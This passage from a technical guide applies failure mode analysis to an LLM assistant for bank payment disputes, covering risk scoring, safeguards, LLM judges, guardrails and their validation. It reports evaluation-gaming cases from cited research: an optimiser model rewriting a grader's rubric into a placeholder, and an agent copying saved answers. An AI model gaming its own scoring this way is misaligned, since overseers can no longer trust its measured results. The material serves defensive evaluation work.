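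Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for listing the ways a product or process can fail and deciding which to deal with first. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, dates the idea to 1949 and credits Ford with bringing it to the car industry in the 1970s. Developers now apply it to language models too. *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System* describes software that rewrites heart-scan reports for patients. Before testing it, the team used FMEA to identify three possible failures: invented clinical implications, omitted changes over time and misread numbers. The first of these occurred in the tests, when the software wrongly inferred in one report that the patient had received a pacemaker.

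In the traditional version, a team scores each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and difficulty of detection (how likely it is to escape notice). The product is the risk priority number, or RPN:

RPN = severity × occurrence × difficulty of detection

The team starts with the highest numbers. Two of the bank's failures show what can go wrong:

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | RPN |
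|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant says a case is open when none exists | 9 | 2 | 3 | 54 |
| Answer runs to six paragraphs | 3 | 6 | 3 | 54 |

The first failure can cost a customer her money and the second wastes half a minute, but they get the same RPN. The formula gives all three scores equal weight, so a frequent minor failure can score the same as a rare severe one. Twenty-four combinations of scores give an RPN of 120. Barsalou points out that one of them is a threat to life with an excellent detection method (10 × 6 × 2) and another is a defect that customers hardly notice (2 × 6 × 10). The scores are also ranks rather than measurements. A severity of 9 is worse than a severity of 3 but not necessarily three times as bad, so it isn't clear what the product of the scores means.

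The remedy is to rank by severity first. The American and German car industries adopted a version of this in a joint 2019 handbook. VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), a summary from the German industry association's quality center, says that a rating called Action Priority replaces the RPN. Engineers look up the three scores in a table that weights severity most and detection least to get a priority of high, medium or low. If the priority is high, they must either act or write down why the existing safeguards are enough.

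The new method doesn't have to mean more work. Barsalou simulated 10,000 combinations of scores and found that acting on every high or medium priority required about as many actions as acting on every RPN of 100 or more. The method mainly changes which failures teams act on.

The bank can sort its rows by severity, then by occurrence, then by difficulty of detection. It first needs a written severity scale, because its first draft rated all four rows "High." On the bank's scale, a failure scores 9 or 10 if a customer could lose money or a legal right without anyone noticing, and 7 or 8 if somebody would probably notice such a loss in time. Delays and extra work score 4 to 6, and annoyances score 1 to 3.

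Sorting strictly by severity also has a flaw, since it puts a severity 9 failure that happens once in ten years above a severity 8 failure that happens every day. The handbook's table is less rigid and gives low priority to a failure with severity 8 and occurrence 1. The bank should allow similar exceptions, with a written reason for each.

The team should also keep the scoring short. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* reports a six-month trial in hospital care for children and adolescents, in which staff proposed 19 processes to analyze and finished analyzing 8. In 7 of the other 11 cases, the participants didn't have time. The bank can score severity for every row and detection only where two rows tie.

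### Can a language model do the scoring?

A model can score 80 failure modes in a minute, but its scores may not match the experts'. In Nair and colleagues' study, the models rated severity at 7.3 on average, while experts rated the same failures at 4.1. The average risk priority number (RPN) was 110 for the models and 36 for the experts.

The models exaggerated the risks, and their scores were also of little use for ranking failures. Given two failures with different scores, the models and the experts agreed on which was riskier only about 53% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. A careful team might get better results, because each participant chose their own model and wrote their own prompts, and some of those models are now old.

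Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, found the opposite bias. Five models and 50 professionals rated the risk in 18 descriptions of a company's security practices on a scale from 0 to 10. The models' ratings averaged 1.94 and the professionals' averaged 3.60. The models ranked the descriptions much better this time, with an average correlation of 0.81 between a model's ratings and the professionals'. The descriptions imitated what companies say about themselves, which is mostly positive, and the models may have given these positive claims too much weight.

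Other results are also mixed. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), models' probability estimates for a ransomware scenario were within 6% of human experts' on average. But in *PhysDox* (2026), which tests whether models can find flaws in plans for measuring the body's signals, models missed 20.2% of the plans with fatal flaws. They rated most of these as having only minor problems, rather than as having none.

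Because the bias can go either way, the bank can't correct it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025) reviews the research and describes dividing the work so that models propose failures and experts set priorities. That division suits the bank, whose specialists should score severity before they see a model's scores, then discuss any row where the two differ by three points or more. Occurrence needs less judgment, because the team can get it from counts in the traces.

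### Six questions for each failure

Severity determines which failures the team deals with first. It doesn't determine whether software or a person should catch them, because some severe failures are easy for software to detect and some trivial ones take an expert. The team can ask six questions about each row, in this order:

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Can the design remove the failure? | Change the design | Continue |
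| Can someone state the criterion exactly? | Use a code check | Consider a classifier, an LLM judge or a person |
| Is the needed information available at run time? | Check before the answer or action takes effect | Obtain the information, or measure afterwards |
| Do experts agree on the verdicts? | Automate the check | Give the decision to a person |
| Can someone reverse the harm? | Let the software act, and review samples later | Block the output or hold it for a person |
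| Does a rule require a person? | Add one, whatever the other answers | Compare the costs |

The first option to consider is changing the design so that a failure can't happen, because then it needs no check. Quality Digest (2020) describes a factory where workers placed metal parts in a drill press by hand and sometimes misaligned them. Engineers wired the press so that it would not start unless the part touched all three reference points. This cost about $25, and the errors disappeared. Similarly, the bank can have software insert the reporting deadline into the answer, and keep a simple code check in case the model states a deadline anyway.

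Skipping this question can waste a lot of effort. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) monitored an unfinished auditing system over 220 runs and used FMEA-style severity levels to decide which findings people should investigate. Software produced 10,453 findings and sent 243 to people. Of those 243, 220 arose because the test setup counted hidden files as missing documents. Another 10,057 findings came from a single fault, which made the system read every document as an invoice. Fixing that fault would have removed 96% of the findings. The fault also hid errors that the researchers had planted in 100 sets of documents, so the monitors' findings looked the same with and without them.

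A criterion is exact if two programmers would turn it into the same code. "The app shows a case number" is exact, unlike "the answer is reassuring without promising a refund." Criteria that people can apply but can't reduce to a formula, such as whether a customer is describing a payment error, fall between these two and suit a classifier or an LLM judge. Zhou's published ratings of what teams can automate are a reasonable first guess, but they cover broad categories, and two failures in the same category can need different safeguards.

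Software can't apply even a clear criterion at run time if it lacks the necessary facts. For example, to check that "the case is for the payment the customer meant," the application has to ask the customer, because only she knows which payment she meant. Other information is available only after many conversations, such as whether the assistant misses more disputes from people who write limited English.

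Expert agreement matters because the team will test any automated check against experts' verdicts. If two dispute specialists label the same 50 conversations and disagree on 15, a check can match both of them on at most 35. The team should first find out why they disagree. A clearer definition may settle most cases, and one person should decide the rest.

When a check has to run depends on whether the error can be undone. If the assistant opens a duplicate case, an investigator can close it the next day, so a later review is enough. But if the assistant tells a customer that a provisional credit is final, the message may bind the bank as soon as the customer reads it, so any check has to run before then.

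Rules that require human review, whether set by law or by the organization, come last because they add to the other safeguards. For example, *A Human-Governed Clinical Informatics Framework for Safe AI-Assisted Mental Health Counseling* proposes that every generated summary remain a draft until a responsible person has assessed it. Software can still check the draft first. Regulation E doesn't require a person to approve a chatbot's answers, so for most rows the bank can choose based on cost.

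### Comparing four policies

Suppose the failure is that the assistant tells a customer to contact the store before the bank will investigate. Compliance staff have removed the outdated FAQ page, but the model still sometimes makes this demand on its own. An LLM judge can check each answer, and the application can replace a flagged answer with the policy's wording. The bank could also ask reviewers to read every answer, or only the flagged ones. The comparison uses these invented but plausible values:

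| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of answers with the failure | 1% |
| L | Average harm when a failure reaches a customer | $200 |
| r | Judge's recall | 0.8 |
| f | Judge's false alarm rate | 0.05 |
| b | Cost of wrongly blocking a good answer | $2 |
| h | Cost of one human review | $3 |
| q | Reviewer's recall | 0.7 |

With 40,000 answers a month, 400 contain the failure. The judge flags 320 of those and 1,980 of the 39,600 good answers.

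| Policy | Expected cost per answer | Result | Failures that reach customers each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | pL | $2.00 | 400 |
| Block every flagged answer | p(1 − r)L + (1 − p)fb | $0.50 | 80 |
| Review every answer | h + p(1 − q)L | $3.60 | 120 |
| Review only flagged answers | [pr + (1 − p)f]h + p(1 − rq)L | $1.05 | 176 |

Each formula is the harm from failures that get through plus the cost of preventing the others. In the last one, the policy stops a failure only if the judge flags the answer and the reviewer agrees, so the share of failures it stops is rq = 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%.

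Blocking is the cheapest policy with these values. Adding a reviewer roughly doubles the cost, mostly because the reviewer wrongly approves 30% of the 320 bad answers that the judge flagged. Releasing those 96 answers adds $0.48 to the cost per answer, while the reviewer's time adds $0.17.

Reviewing everything costs the most and lets through more failures than blocking does, because the reviewer here is assumed to miss more than the judge. That assumption is plausible. According to Quality Digest, the car industry's handbook doesn't allow human inspection of a manufacturing process a detection score better than 6 out of 10, where 1 is best.

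Reviewers become worth the money when a wrong block is expensive. Blocking and reviewing flagged answers cost the same when

b = {[pr + (1 − p)f]h + pr(1 − q)L} ÷ [(1 − p)f] = ($0.1725 + $0.48) ÷ 0.0495 ≈ $13

Reviewing flagged answers is cheaper than blocking them automatically when b, the cost of a wrong block, is above about $13. If a wrong block only means that a customer reads the policy's wording instead of a friendlier sentence, $2 is a high estimate for b. If it stops her from opening a case about a $64 payment, b could easily exceed $13. The bank can therefore let software block sentences on its own, but a person should review the decision before software refuses to open a case.

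Reviewing every conversation can still make sense for a small group in which failures are common. Suppose the assistant would mislead 30% of customers who report a stolen card late, each mistake costs $500 on average, and a specialist spends $30 worth of time on each conversation. Without a check, the mistakes would cost an average of $150 per conversation. Having the specialist handle every conversation would cost $30 + 0.3 × 0.3 × $500 = $75 per conversation, even if the specialist made the same mistake in 30% of the conversations where the assistant would have made it.

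### Why most flags are false

Only 320 of the judge's 2,300 monthly flags are real:

pr ÷ [pr + (1 − p)f] = 0.008 ÷ 0.0575 ≈ 14%

If 1% of answers contain a failure, an automated judge that catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good answers will be wrong about most of the answers it flags. Out of 1,000 answers, it would flag 8 of the 10 bad ones and about 50 of the 990 good ones, so only about 14% of its flags would be correct. If 10% of answers contained the failure, 64% of the same judge's flags would be correct.

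A detector's flags will be correct much more often on a test set full of failures than in use, where failures are rarer. *InvestPhilBench* (2026), which tests how well models explain the procedures of expert investors, also measured its automatic failure detectors on 200 answers. One detector looked for invented conditions in the procedure, which appeared in 31 of the answers. It raised 21 flags, of which 16 (76%) were correct. If only 1% of answers had the problem, about 15% of its flags would be correct at the same recall and false alarm rate.

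The bank should expect something similar when it moves from a test set to real customers. A reviewer who dismisses six out of seven flags may also start to dismiss valid ones, which would lower q.

### What the comparison assumes

An r of 0.8 may be optimistic. The detector for invented conditions caught only 52% of them, and the weakest of the four detectors with published figures caught 22% of the failures it was meant to detect. With an r of 0.5, blocking costs $1.10 per answer and reviewing flagged answers costs $1.46. The four policies stay in the same order, but blocking saves much less than it does with an r of 0.8.

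The formulas also assume that the judge's and the reviewer's errors are independent, that is, that the reviewer is as likely to recognize a failure the judge flagged as any other. If both find the same failures obvious, together they could stop up to 70% of failures instead of 56%. If each is good at catching what the other misses, they could stop as few as 50%. The break-even value of b could therefore be from about $7.50 to $15.60, so blocking is the better choice at $2 in either case.

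Shared errors do more harm when the bank adds a second judge and blocks whatever either one flags. Two judges with a recall of 0.8 would together miss only 4% of failures (0.2 × 0.2) if their errors were independent, but two copies of the same model may miss nearly 20%, because both may miss mostly the same failures. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* warns against multiplying reliabilities in this way without evidence of independence, and cites experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together.

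L is an average, and it can hide a few very large losses. An L of about $200 could mean that 99 failures cost $50 each and one costs $15,000. If the judge tends to miss the expensive kind, blocking is much worse than the formula suggests. The team should give the expensive kind of failure its own row, with its own L and r.

The comparison also leaves out some smaller costs. It assumes that reviewers never reject a good answer and that customers don't mind waiting, and both assumptions favor review. It assigns no cost to correctly blocked answers, although the customer still has to read a replacement. Charging the same $2 for correct blocks would raise the cost of blocking by less than two cents per answer.

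All these values are guesses until the bank has measured its own, and L is the hardest to estimate. But the team doesn't need exact figures, because with the other values unchanged, blocking is better than having no check as long as the failure affects more than about one answer in 1,600.

### The completed inventory

The team has applied the six questions to its eight most important rows. It sorted the rows by severity, then occurrence, then difficulty of detection.

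| Failure mode | Cause and effect | Severity, occurrence | Safeguard | Reason for the choice | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant doesn't recognize a payment error as a dispute | Customers describe errors in many ways; no case opens | 9, 7 | Classifier reads each message; a flag adds an "Open a dispute" button | Nobody can list every wording, but specialists agree on most examples, and a false alarm costs only an extra button | Product team |
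| Answer states the wrong deadline | Old policy or dropped condition; customer reports too late | 9, 5 | Software calculates and inserts the date; code check blocks any other deadline | The rule is exact and the dates are on file | Engineering |
| Assistant offers fewer cases to customers who write limited English | Model handles unfamiliar wording worse; these customers lose valid claims | 9, 4 | Paired tests before each release; compliance staff interpret any gap | No single answer reveals the failure | Compliance |
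| Assistant tells a customer who reports a stolen card late that he has no protection | Model overextends the 60-day rule; he never claims money the bank owes him | 9, 2 | Dispute specialist takes over the conversation | The answer depends on facts that aren't on file, and the customer may never learn of the mistake | Dispute team |
| Assistant says a case is open when none exists | Tool call timed out; nobody investigates | 9, 2 | App takes the status from the case system; code check requires a case number | The criterion is exact and the record is available at once | Engineering |
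| Assistant requires the customer to try the merchant first | Outdated FAQ page or the model's own habit; investigation starts late | 8, 3 | Compliance removes the page; LLM judge checks answers, and the app replaces flagged ones with the policy's wording | The wording varies but experts agree on what the law forbids, and a wrong block costs little | Compliance |
| Assistant opens a case for the wrong payment | Two payments look alike; investigators examine the wrong one | 5, 4 | Customer confirms the date and amount | Only she knows which payment she means, and staff can correct a mistake | Product team |
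| Answer runs to six paragraphs | Conflicting instructions; customer skims | 3, 6 | Code check counts sentences and records the result without blocking | The criterion is exact, but the harm is too small to justify withholding an answer | Product team |

An employee decides what the customer hears in only one of the eight rows, the late report of a stolen card. That row goes to an employee partly because the bank doesn't record when each customer noticed that the card was missing. If the bank began recording this, software could do part of the calculation, and the team should ask the six questions about that row again.

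## Building and testing automated checks

Five of the eight rows in the bank's inventory use software to check a message or an answer while the customer waits. The hardest of these checks is the LLM judge that looks for answers telling the customer to try the merchant first, because no fixed rule covers every way of saying that.

### Writing the criterion

A check needs a criterion that every answer either passes or fails. A scale from 1 to 5 only postpones the decision, because the application still has to send the answer or withhold it. Each criterion should also cover only one failure mode, so the team knows what to fix when an answer fails.

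The engineer's first draft is "the answer handles contact with the merchant appropriately," which two people could easily apply differently. The dispute specialist and the compliance officer replace it:

> Fail the answer if it says or implies that the customer must contact the merchant before the bank will open or investigate a dispute. Otherwise, pass it.

They also decide some borderline cases and attach them to the criterion:

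| Answer | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Please ask the store first. If they can't help, we'll open a case." | Fail | The case depends on contacting the store |
| "The store may refund you faster, but you can open a dispute now." | Pass | The customer has a choice |
| "Have you spoken to the store yet?" (with no offer of a case) | Fail | She is likely to take it as a condition |
| "The store requires a receipt for returns." | Pass | This is the store's rule, not the bank's |

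### Choosing the simplest check

The bank's six questions and the advice on hamel.dev both favor a code check wherever an objective rule can identify the failure. A code check is cheaper and faster than an LLM judge, and an engineer can see exactly why it fired. A classifier makes sense when the team has many labeled examples and the criterion rarely changes.

One guardrail can combine these methods. *BACGUARD* (2026) describes software that blocks web requests for data the user has no right to see. Fixed rules made 88% to 90% of its decisions, and a language model handled the rest, mainly by checking responses for leaked data. In one test application, the model caught a leak that the rules had missed.

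The bank could similarly run its judge only on answers that contain a word such as "store" or "merchant." This would save money but miss an answer such as "You'll need to sort this out with them first," so the team should test the word filter on every known failure before relying on it.

### Placing the check

| Position | What the check can see | Example at the bank | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
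| Before the model | Customer's message | Classifier looks for a description of a payment error | Can't see what the assistant will say |
| Before a tool call | Tool, details and conversation so far | Code confirms that the payment belongs to the customer | Doesn't run if the model calls no tool |
| After the model | Finished answer | Judge looks for a demand to contact the merchant | Can't undo a tool call |

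When checks run one after another, their delays add up. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) gives the total time as the sum of the input check, the model, the output check and the network calls to the two checks. If the bank's input classifier takes 0.05 seconds, the model 2 seconds and the judge 1 second, the customer waits at least 3.05 seconds. Running the classifier alongside the model saves at most 0.05 seconds. The judge adds more delay because it can't start until the answer is complete, and the app can't show the answer word by word while the model writes it.

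Where a check runs can also affect its accuracy. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guardrails for robots that follow instructions. Llama Guard's false alarm rate was 2.68% when it checked at the perception stage, but 18.39% when it checked the robot's plan. The researchers suggest this is because a detailed plan contains action verbs that look risky out of context. The bank should therefore test each check on the kind of text it will receive.

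### Deciding what happens next

The inventory already lists the policy's wording as the fallback for a demand to contact the merchant, and the dispute specialist as the escalation for a late report of a stolen card. The software should block any tool call that uses another customer's account, since nothing about it is worth correcting, but it can return feedback when a field is missing.

The team also has to decide what happens when a check breaks, such as when a judge times out or returns text that the software can't read. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a case in which one language model graded software projects from 1 to 5, and another kept rewriting the grader's instructions to bring its grades closer to a set of reference scores. One rewrite replaced the grading rubric with a placeholder. The grader then returned text without grades, and the software silently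 filled in a 3 for each missing grade. Because 3 was closer to the average reference score than the grader's usual 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 points to 0.92. The software selected the broken instructions as the best version, and only a person's audit caught the mistake.

To avoid this, the bank's software should record "no verdict" as a separate result, never as a pass or an average score. Engineers say that a check fails open if the application carries on without it, and fails closed if the application stops. The right choice depends on the harm:

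| Check that breaks | What the application does |
|---|---|
| Case number lookup | Fails closed: says it can't confirm the case and gives the dispute team's number |
| Judge for merchant demands | Fails closed: shows the policy's wording |
| Classifier for payment errors | Shows the "Open a dispute" button after every message |
| Sentence count | Fails open: sends the answer |

The software should also alert an engineer when missing verdicts become common. Otherwise, a check that has been failing open for a month looks the same as one that has found no problems.

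### A test of guardrails on tool calls

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) measures how much guardrails on tool calls help. It contains 580 scenarios in six areas, including customer service and finance. In 182 of them, a tool returns something troublesome, such as an error, incomplete data or hidden instructions. The researchers tested six models, most from late 2025: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Max and GPT-OSS-120B. The best combination of model and software platform succeeded about 75% of the time.

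The researchers sorted failures into five types. The shares below are for Claude Opus 4.5 on LlamaIndex, one of three platforms in the test:

| Failure type | Share of failures | Possible example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Required tool call missing | 45.8% | Assistant never opens the case |
| Same call repeated | 22.3% | Assistant keeps loading the same list of payments |
| Invalid or missing details | 15.4% | Call has the wrong payment number |
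| Wrong tool | 15.3% | Assistant searches the policy instead of looking up a case |
| Wrong order | 1.2% | Assistant opens a case before the customer confirms the payment |

Three guardrails then checked each proposed tool call. One looked for faulty details, another for a required tool the agent had skipped, and the third for irrelevant or redundant calls. The agent could retry twice. The paper calls these guardrails "rule-based," but Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran all three, so they are LLM judges.

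Without guardrails, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 151 scenarios on LlamaIndex and passed 429. With them, it passed 30 of the 151 it had failed (19.9%) and failed 2 of the 429 it had passed (0.5%), so its success rate rose from 74% to 79%. Random variation probably explains little of this gain, because it would have turned about as many passes into failures as failures into passes. Guardrails raised the success rates of all six models by 2.8 to 7.7 percentage points, while adding safety instructions to the prompt raised Claude Opus 4.5's by only 0.4.

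The 0.5% is the share of successful tasks that the guardrails spoiled. It leaves out good calls that a guardrail questioned if the agent still finished the task, so there may have been more false alarms than this. The figure is also based on only two spoiled tasks, so the true rate could be as high as about 1.7%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote the scenarios and graded the results, so the guardrails may have steered agents toward behavior that it grades highly. Its grades matched human judgments in 56 of 60 sampled cases. Seven of the eight authors work at Vectara, whose platform was one of the three tested. Their affiliation is less of a concern for the guardrail result, because that result comes from LlamaIndex and scores differed little between platforms.

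These guardrails, like the Cedar rules, run only when an agent proposes a tool call, so they can't catch a missing call, which was the most common failure for Claude Opus 4.5. The bank therefore still needs the classifier that reads the customer's message.

### Validating an LLM judge

The team can trust a judge only after comparing its verdicts with an expert's. The guide on hamel.dev recommends 100 to 200 expert labels for each failure mode, divided into three sets. The first set, 10% to 20% of the labels, can supply examples for the judge's prompt. The second, 40% to 45%, is a development set for improving the prompt, and the rest are a test set for one final measurement. The development and test sets should each contain 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 failures if possible.

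Suppose the bank wants 200 labels for its merchant judge. If 1% of answers make the demand, a random sample of 200 would include only about two failures, so the team has to search its traces for more. Searching finds the obvious wordings most easily, which makes the judge look more accurate than it is. The team should therefore include every failure the specialist found by reading.

The specialist labels the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The engineer runs the judge on the development set, reads each disagreement and revises the prompt. Some disagreements will turn out to be labeling mistakes or gaps in the criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* (hamel.dev) describes this process as a loop that continues until agreement is acceptable, and starts again after a material change or at a periodic review.

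The test set has to stay out of this loop, because a prompt can improve on the answers used to tune it without improving on others. In Wahi's study, a judge matched the reference scores for 80% of the 15 software projects used for tuning but only 52% of all 54, which implies about 41% of the other 39. Part of this gap may come from the labels, since people scored the first 15 and a model scored the rest. If the bank changes its prompt after seeing the test results, it needs a new test set.

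The final test might give these results:

| | Judge flags the answer | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert fails the answer | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| Expert passes it | 2 | 43 | 45 |

The judge's recall is 34 ÷ 40 = 85%, and its false alarm rate is 2 ÷ 45 = 4.4%. With so few answers, the 95% confidence intervals (the ranges of true values reasonably consistent with the results) are wide, running from 71% to 93% for recall and from 1% to 15% for false alarms. The judge could be wrongly flagging between 500 and 5,900 of the 39,600 good answers each month.

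More good answers would narrow the second range, and they are easy to find because almost any random answer is one. Suppose the specialist labels another 300 good answers and the judge flags none. If the true false alarm rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. More generally, the upper 95% bound after n independent trials with no failures is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

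A check that raises no false alarms in 300 trials could still have a false alarm rate of up to about 1%, or almost 400 false alarms a month. *BACGUARD* blocked none of 1,732 legitimate requests and reports an upper bound of 0.22%, using a slightly more cautious formula. A program generated those requests, so the bound may not hold for real users.

### Estimating how often the assistant fails

A judge's flags don't directly give the failure rate, because some are false and the judge also misses some failures. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction, which in terms of flags is

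failure rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false alarm rate)

If a judge with a recall of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.05 flags 5.75% of answers, the corrected failure rate is 0.0075 ÷ 0.75 = 1%. But if its false alarm rate is really 0.04, the corrected rate is 2.3%. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the team needs about 200 labels to get a confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points. That precision is useful for a common failure but almost useless for one that affects 1% of answers.

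*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that the same correction could produce intervals covering more than three-quarters of the possible range, while other methods of combining human labels with a judge's verdicts gave narrower intervals. However, Lee and colleagues show that existing alternatives can be biased when the labeled answers differ from those in use. The bank's labeled answers do differ, because it deliberately searched for failures.

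For a rare failure, the bank can have the specialist read a random sample of the flagged answers. If 28 of 200 are real failures (14%), then about 322 of the month's 2,300 flags are real. Dividing 322 by the recall of 0.8 gives about 400 failures. This estimate depends much less on the false alarm rate, but it still requires a good estimate of recall.

### When the evaluation itself fails

The broken grader is one of the failures that Wahi collected over several months of using software to improve prompts automatically, mostly for reviewing contracts. The September 2026 paper counts eleven, although its catalog has twelve entries. It sorts them into four classes:

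| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Bias in the judge | Judge praised code that silently discarded errors as "defensive" |
| Faults in the measuring software | Software replaced missing grades with a 3 |
| Wrong reference labels | A data-processing error marked faulty contracts as acceptable |
| Gaming the score | An agent found the saved answers and copied them |

Wahi's main rule is that a rejection by ordinary software always overrides a judge's approval. Before a judge sees a proposed prompt change, the software checks that the change is small, doesn't tell the model to use tools it shouldn't, and leaves the required output format intact. If the judge approves, the software applies the change, reruns the tests, and undoes the change if the score falls.

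The last step matters because the judge reads only the text of the change. In about 50 rounds, the safeguards recorded 13 rejections or reversals. Six were changes that the judge had approved but that lowered the score, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The count of 13 may be slightly too high, since it includes the placeholder incident, which the paper elsewhere credits to a human audit.

Under this rule, the bank never sends an answer that announces a case without a case number, however highly a judge rates it. But a mechanical rule can also be wrong. The rule that forbade opening any case after 60 days would have blocked valid disputes, and letting it override the judge would have made the mistake harder to correct. A mechanical rule should take priority only where someone has tested its exceptions.

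Wahi lists three failures as unsolved, including judges that treat a trivial defect as more serious than a substantive one and judges that reject correct reasoning because its wording differs from the reference. In one example of the first failure, an agent correctly flagged an illegal 36-month contract term, but the judge failed it for not flagging a stray semicolon. Wahi proposes score limits to reduce excessive leniency but has not measured whether they work.

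Rewriting the grader's rubric also helped little. The most effective change was having the grader explain its reasoning before giving a score, which raised exact agreement with the reference scores from 42.6% to 51.9%. That is only five more projects out of 54, and three more than with the original rubric. The change takes almost no effort, so it is still worth trying. All of these observations come from one family of models and mostly small test sets.

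### Combining several checks

Suppose the bank runs ten checks on every answer and withholds it if any of them fires. If each wrongly flags 2% of good answers and their errors are independent, the formula for checking an answer claim by claim also gives the share of good answers withheld:

1 − (1 − 0.02)^10 = 18%

Together, the ten checks would wrongly flag more than 7,000 good answers a month. To keep the total false alarm rate at 2%, each check would need a rate of about 0.2%. With each check at 2%, the total could be as low as 2% if all ten flagged the same answers, or as high as 20% if no two flagged the same one. The team has to run all ten checks together to measure the actual total.

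Two checks let fewer failures through when their errors are independent than when they tend to miss the same cases. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this on 560 dangerous tool calls. Two LLM judges each missed 10.5% of the calls. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same call 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time. When a judge that missed 10.5% was paired with a set of fixed rules that missed 13.4%, both missed only 1.3% of the calls, close to the 1.4% expected under independence. Using judges from different companies helped little.

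A team that already has one judge will therefore usually gain more from adding a code check than from adding a second judge. But the rules in the code check have to cover the right subject. The rules in Yang's AgentTrust software were not designed for cloud services and similar systems, and they missed 53% of the dangerous calls in a collection about those systems. Adding rules for that subject caught more of the calls, but none that three judges together had missed.

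Yang's results also depended on whether escalations to human review counted as catches. One judge escalated 47 of the 560 calls. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those counted as caught and 9.8% if they didn't. The bank should count an escalation as a catch only if a person reads it in time.

### Missed harm, lost usefulness and delay

Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, argue that no guardrail can minimize missed harm, lost usefulness and delay all at once. They tested commercial products, small classifiers and general models used as judges. The table gives some of their results as F1 scores, where 1 is perfect:

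| Guardrail | Harmful requests | Harmless requests that look harmful | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Content Safety | 0.010 | 1.000 | 0.07 s |
| Enkrypt AI | 0.904 | 0.920 | 0.05 s |
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 0.940 | 0.975 | 1.0 s |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, simple prompt | 0.982 | 0.873 | 2.2 s |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, step-by-step reasoning | 0.986 | 0.857 | 8.6 s |

Azure's perfect score on harmless requests means little, because its filter also let through nearly all of the harmful ones in this test. Reasoning almost quadrupled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's delay and barely changed either score, though it helped more with very long prompts.

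A team faces this trade-off when it makes one guardrail stricter, but some products are simply better than others. In the same two tests, Guardrails AI's product was slower than Enkrypt AI's and scored lower on both kinds of request. Kumar and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI, so an independent comparison would be useful. The models they tested are also old now.

In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026), adding guardrails to software that reads security logs raised recall on 200 hostile inputs from 25% to 94.5%, with one false alarm in 1,000 ordinary log lines. But the median delay rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds because three language model calls ran in sequence. Security staff might accept that delay, but most of the bank's customers wouldn't.

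Other guardrails are much faster. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports 46 milliseconds for a single prompt. In *Persona Guardrail*'s load test, at least 90% of calls took less than 100 milliseconds, but the slowest 1% took longer once a single processor received 30 requests a second. The bank should therefore test speed with as many users as it expects at its busiest hour.

In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, the drop in safe tasks completed closely tracked the guardrail's false alarm rate. The robot completed 61.87% of safe tasks without a guardrail and 59.20% with the least disruptive one. Delays varied more widely, and the slowest guardrail made the robot take about 20 times as long.

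Published figures rarely allow a direct comparison between guardrails. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examined six published defenses and found that only three reported a usable false alarm rate, each measured under different conditions. The bank can use such figures to choose which guardrails to try, but it should base the final choice on how they perform on its own conversations.

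### Building a regression suite

A regression suite is a saved set of tests that the team reruns to find out whether a change has broken something that used to work. hamel.dev recommends starting with examples of important workflows and adding confirmed failures, and says that these sets often grow to 100 or more cases. The bank's suite would contain:

- ordinary requests that must keep working, such as opening a case for a double charge
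- every confirmed failure, including those found in complaints
- good answers that a check wrongly blocked
- the compliance officer's cases on deadlines and exceptions
- the paired messages in fluent and limited English

The team reruns the suite whenever it changes the prompt, the model, a document, a tool or a check, and should also rerun it on a schedule to catch unannounced model changes. In Yang's tests, an older version of Claude Opus answered 50 of 112 batches meant for a newer one, and in 36 of these the switch was visible only in the model name recorded with each call. The bank should log the model name for both its assistant and its judge.

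A model update can make a check less reliable even if its threshold stays the same. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and counts one as damaged if an update at least doubles its false alarm rate or cuts it by at least half. The bank could treat changes of that size as a warning. A sharp fall in false alarms can mean that the check now flags less of everything, including the cases it should catch.

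Suppose a customer complains that the assistant told her to "try the shop before we get involved," and the judge missed it. The team turns this into a test in five steps:

1. The engineer saves the trace with all version numbers and removes personal data.
2. The specialist writes down the facts that a correct answer must include and the state the case system should be in afterwards.
3. The engineer runs the customer's message 20 times to measure how often the failure occurs, and gives the original answer to the judge as a separate test.
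4. The team fixes the prompt or the judge, then reruns the new tests and the whole suite.
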